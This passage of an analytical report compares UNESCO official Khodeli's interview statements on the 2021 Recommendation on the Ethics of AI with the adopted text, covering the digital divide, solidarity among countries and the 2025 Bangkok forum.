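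That is a reason for having the text, but it doesn't answer the criticism. UN News called the sentence an explicit ban, which overstates it, because the sentence only says "should not" and the Recommendation is voluntary. Paragraph 26 also doesn't define "mass surveillance", so a government could claim that its own system is targeted policing. The sentence is more useful to critics, because Computer Weekly noted that China had never before agreed in an international forum to end mass surveillance with AI, and campaigners can now cite that agreement when they criticize China.

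## How Khodeli has described the Recommendation in public

When the General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, Gabriela Ramos and Audrey Azoulay spoke to journalists on UNESCO's behalf. Khodeli's earliest known public statement about it came more than two years later, when he already headed the unit that helps governments apply it. Reporters have quoted him in four known interviews, three of them from around the time of UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok.

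| Date | Interviewer | Main audience | Khodeli's words in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | UN News, after the second Global Forum, in Slovenia | General public | Two paragraphs |
| 24 June 2025 | Jakarta Post, the day before the Bangkok forum's official opening | Readers in Indonesia | Two short quotations and some paraphrase |
| 26 June 2025 | South China Morning Post, at the Bangkok forum | Readers in Hong Kong and abroad | One sentence and two quoted phrases |
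| Soon after the Bangkok forum | Bangkok Post | Readers in Thailand | Two quotations and some paraphrase, known from another outlet's retelling |

None of the known quotations is about how the experts drafted the text or how governments negotiated it.

### The interview of February 2024

The interview that quotes Khodeli at greatest length is UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers*, an edited discussion from the UN podcast "The Lid Is On". Conor Lennon of UN News spoke to Khodeli, Chile's science minister Aisen Etcheverry, and Microsoft vice president Mary Snapp, who had all attended the forum in Slovenia. Khodeli's part is about 125 words long.

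Khodeli said that "tackling the digital divide is a big part of the UNESCO recommendations", referring to the gap between those who have access to digital technology and those who don't. He also said that the fruits of scientific progress "should be equitably divided amongst all peoples", which he called one of the ideas on which UNESCO is based. He applied this idea to AI because AI could do so much for economic and social development. From this he concluded that a discussion of AI ethics should involve the countries of the global south in "the global governance of AI", and not be confined to the technologically advanced countries where the companies are.

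Khodeli may not have chosen to focus on inequality. In the published version, his answer directly follows Etcheverry's remark that many people have no access to digital tools and that countries need to cooperate to change this. Lennon asked Snapp, whose employer had just signed an agreement with UNESCO, what companies should do. So the interview doesn't show that Khodeli considers inequality the most important part of the Recommendation.

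### The three points and the adopted text

The first point is accurate. In UNESCO's published text, the principle of fairness and non-discrimination (paragraphs 28 to 30) asks Member States to reduce digital divides, including gaps in connectivity, data, knowledge and skills, and to give everyone access to AI and a part in its development. Whether the divide is a "big part" of the Recommendation depends on how one counts. The policy area on development and international cooperation has only six of the 81 policy paragraphs, but the values, the governance chapter and the chapter on education and research also contain related provisions.

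Khodeli spoke only of divisions between peoples and countries. The principle also covers divisions within a country, for example between cities and rural areas, or between people with and without disabilities. Etcheverry gave an example that better fits divisions within a country. A Chilean benefits agency uses a model to predict who is least likely to claim the money they are entitled to, then sends staff to visit them.

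His second point goes further than the Recommendation. If the fruits of science should be "equitably divided", every people has a claim to a share. The UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights already gave everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits in 1948. The Recommendation names sharing benefits as one of its aims and gives the most advanced countries a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced. But it doesn't set the size of anyone's share, and its policy area on development lets each Member State decide how much to contribute.

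On the third point, Khodeli was more cautious than the Recommendation. He wanted to "reach out" to countries of the global south and involve them in the conversation, which sounds as if countries already taking part were inviting them to join. Under paragraph 60, Member States should ensure that poorer countries take an active part in international discussions, and should help pay for it. The Recommendation refers to low- and middle-income countries instead of using the term "global south", and it singles out the least developed, landlocked and small island states. This is a narrower and more practical way to decide who should get help first.

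Khodeli's emphasis on these provisions does not show that he contributed them. UNESCO's background paper proposed solidarity as a principle in April 2020, possibly before he returned to Paris.

### The interviews around the Bangkok forum

By June 2025 Khodeli was talking mainly about putting the Recommendation into practice. *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (Tasyarani, 2025) quotes him calling AI "a great opportunity" and praising the Indonesian authorities, who had been "very serious in their engagement with UNESCO on the readiness assessment". Indonesia was one of about 60 countries using the assessment. Khodeli had worked in Jakarta until 2020, running UNESCO's social science programme.

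He also talked about the assessment's less flattering findings. Indonesia needs nine million more technology workers by 2030. It has about 84 women online for every 100 men, and about 12 per cent of women graduated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 27 per cent of men. Tasyarani wrote that Indonesia was behind other Southeast Asian countries on these figures. They relate to two of the Recommendation's policy areas, education and gender, and the gender chapter asks governments to bring more girls and women into science and technology. This is the closest Khodeli comes in any known interview to applying particular provisions to a particular country. However, the article does not make clear which figures he cited and which the reporter took from the assessment.

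Two days later he spoke to the South China Morning Post, whose story The Star also ran as *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). Khodeli said that countries had their own priorities for now, with some highlighting "security" and others wanting "access to AI". He denied that the forum was "a talk shop" and called it a workshop where members could "exchange notes". Although UNESCO had paid for the newspaper's trip to Bangkok, the reporter noted that neither the United States nor China had sent a government delegation and that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had not attended.

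The forum did bring in the countries that Khodeli had wanted to involve in 2024. The 35 ministers who attended came mainly from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America, and they could compare their readiness assessments without help from the United States or China. But the responsibility of solidarity in paragraph 28 falls on the most technologically advanced countries, and the two leading ones did not attend. Exchanging notes at a workshop can help governments write better policy, but it can't do much to give them access to computing power that others own.

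In his interview with the Bangkok Post, which survives in a retelling, The Thaiger's *UNESCO*, Khodeli hoped that members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would work together on computing and cloud capacity, because many AI systems need a lot of computing power and resources are limited. He also said that most investment in AI has commercial purposes, although the technology could bring large advances in medicine, agriculture and urban planning. The Recommendation lists infrastructure among countries' contributions to international cooperation. But its principle of solidarity calls for the most advanced countries to help the least advanced, while Khodeli proposed that neighbours pool what they have, which may be more realistic when the richest countries don't attend.

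Khodeli made his most direct comment on the Recommendation in the same interview, saying that people should stop concentrating on ethical principles and frameworks because they already had a framework. "We need action and impact," he said. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, gave this view some support at the Bangkok forum. He said that countries could easily agree on terms such as transparency but that putting them into practice was much harder, according to The Star.

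Still, the difficulty is partly in the framework itself. For example, governments never settled who should receive the code or datasets that a company may have to share in grave cases. Khodeli considers the discussion finished, but a country that wants to act on this provision must have that discussion first.

The Thaiger also reports that UNESCO advocates "governance rather than regulation", meaning that governments should use investment and incentives as well as rules. The phrase would fit Khodeli's other remarks, but the article attributes it, along with the passages on pooling data and harmonising policy across the region, to UNESCO rather than to him.

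### Appearances without recorded words

Khodeli has spoken at other events, but the available accounts of them give only his name, a biography or the session's subject.

In 2023 he was listed for a panel on the Recommendation at the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society, with people from Intel, Globethics and a federation of computing societies. The session description in ITU's programme is critical of companies for releasing tools such as ChatGPT to a global public as "experimental", with little sign that they had assessed the ethical effects. It adds that Member States needed to begin "moving from principles to practice". UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector is named as the organiser, so the description is good evidence of the sector's position, but it isn't evidence of what Khodeli said.

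The speaker page from MWC Barcelona contains none of his remarks either. The organisers of the 13 May 2025 panel on brain data published a summary of its topic, which was how to protect people's privacy as neuroscience reveals more about the brain. Khodeli's unit deals with AI, but his 2023 biography also lists neurotechnology among his subjects, so he might have discussed brain data without mentioning the Recommendation.

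He also took part in events connected with the Bangkok forum. The Story Thailand's *Thailand to host first UNESCO AI Ethics Forum in 2025* describes a press conference at which he and the heads of two Thai technology agencies discussed the readiness assessment. It summarises the three speakers together, so no view can be attributed to Khodeli alone. On 23 June 2025 he was due to speak at a side event on AI and global insecurity. *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025) describes those at this event and a related one as scholars, practitioners and policymakers. BRIDGES links to a recording. If Khodeli spoke at length, it would be a better source for his views than any of the press interviews.

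No known statement by Khodeli on the Recommendation dates from 2026. Statements by Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, are sometimes easy to mistake for his. Beridze had no known part in the Recommendation.

### UNESCO's line and Khodeli's own views

Dafna Feinholz, who was very probably Khodeli's superior during the negotiations, publicly presented the draft at the Internet Governance Forum in November 2020 and at the World Intellectual Property Organization in September 2021. Feinholz emphasised the draft's global scope, strong language, attention to how governments should act, and coverage of the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research and design to the end of its use.

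Khodeli repeats two of these four themes. His remarks on the global south are about global scope, though he is more concerned with who takes part than with how many countries the text covers. His call for "action and impact" continues Feinholz's emphasis on "how", which goes back to the background paper of April 2020. His wording is almost the same as that of the 2023 session description, written two years earlier. He doesn't mention the strong language or the life cycle in any known quotation. The difference probably reflects timing more than opinion, since Feinholz had to persuade governments to adopt the draft, whereas Khodeli had to persuade them to use a text they had adopted years before.

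In the remarks that reporters have quoted, Khodeli also leaves out the provision that attracted the most attention in 2021, the rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance. Ramos, whom the South China Morning Post called UNESCO's lead spokeswoman on the text, stressed that provision. Nor does Khodeli mention the ethical impact assessment, human oversight or legal personality, or describe any harm that AI might cause. The first clause of UNESCO's preamble, by contrast, recognises "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts".

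One possible reason is that Khodeli's unit depends on governments volunteering for the readiness assessment, so he has little to gain from bringing up their surveillance systems in an interview. But the quotations come to only a few hundred words, which reporters selected from longer conversations. He may well have discussed the risks in parts they left out.

For similar reasons, the interviews are weak evidence of what Khodeli personally thinks. Reporters approached him as the head of a UNESCO unit, mostly around UNESCO's own forums, and he answered in that capacity. UN staff may hold private convictions, but their standards of conduct restrict them from publicly taking sides on controversial matters. He also paid the compliments expected of a diplomat, telling an Indonesian newspaper that Indonesia was very serious about the assessment and a Thai one that "the global spotlight is on Thailand".

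Khodeli may believe everything he says in public about the Recommendation. As head of the unit, he may even have helped write the UNESCO position he repeats. A remark that departs from that position, or an article in his own name that criticises part of the text, would be stronger evidence of his personal view, but neither is known.
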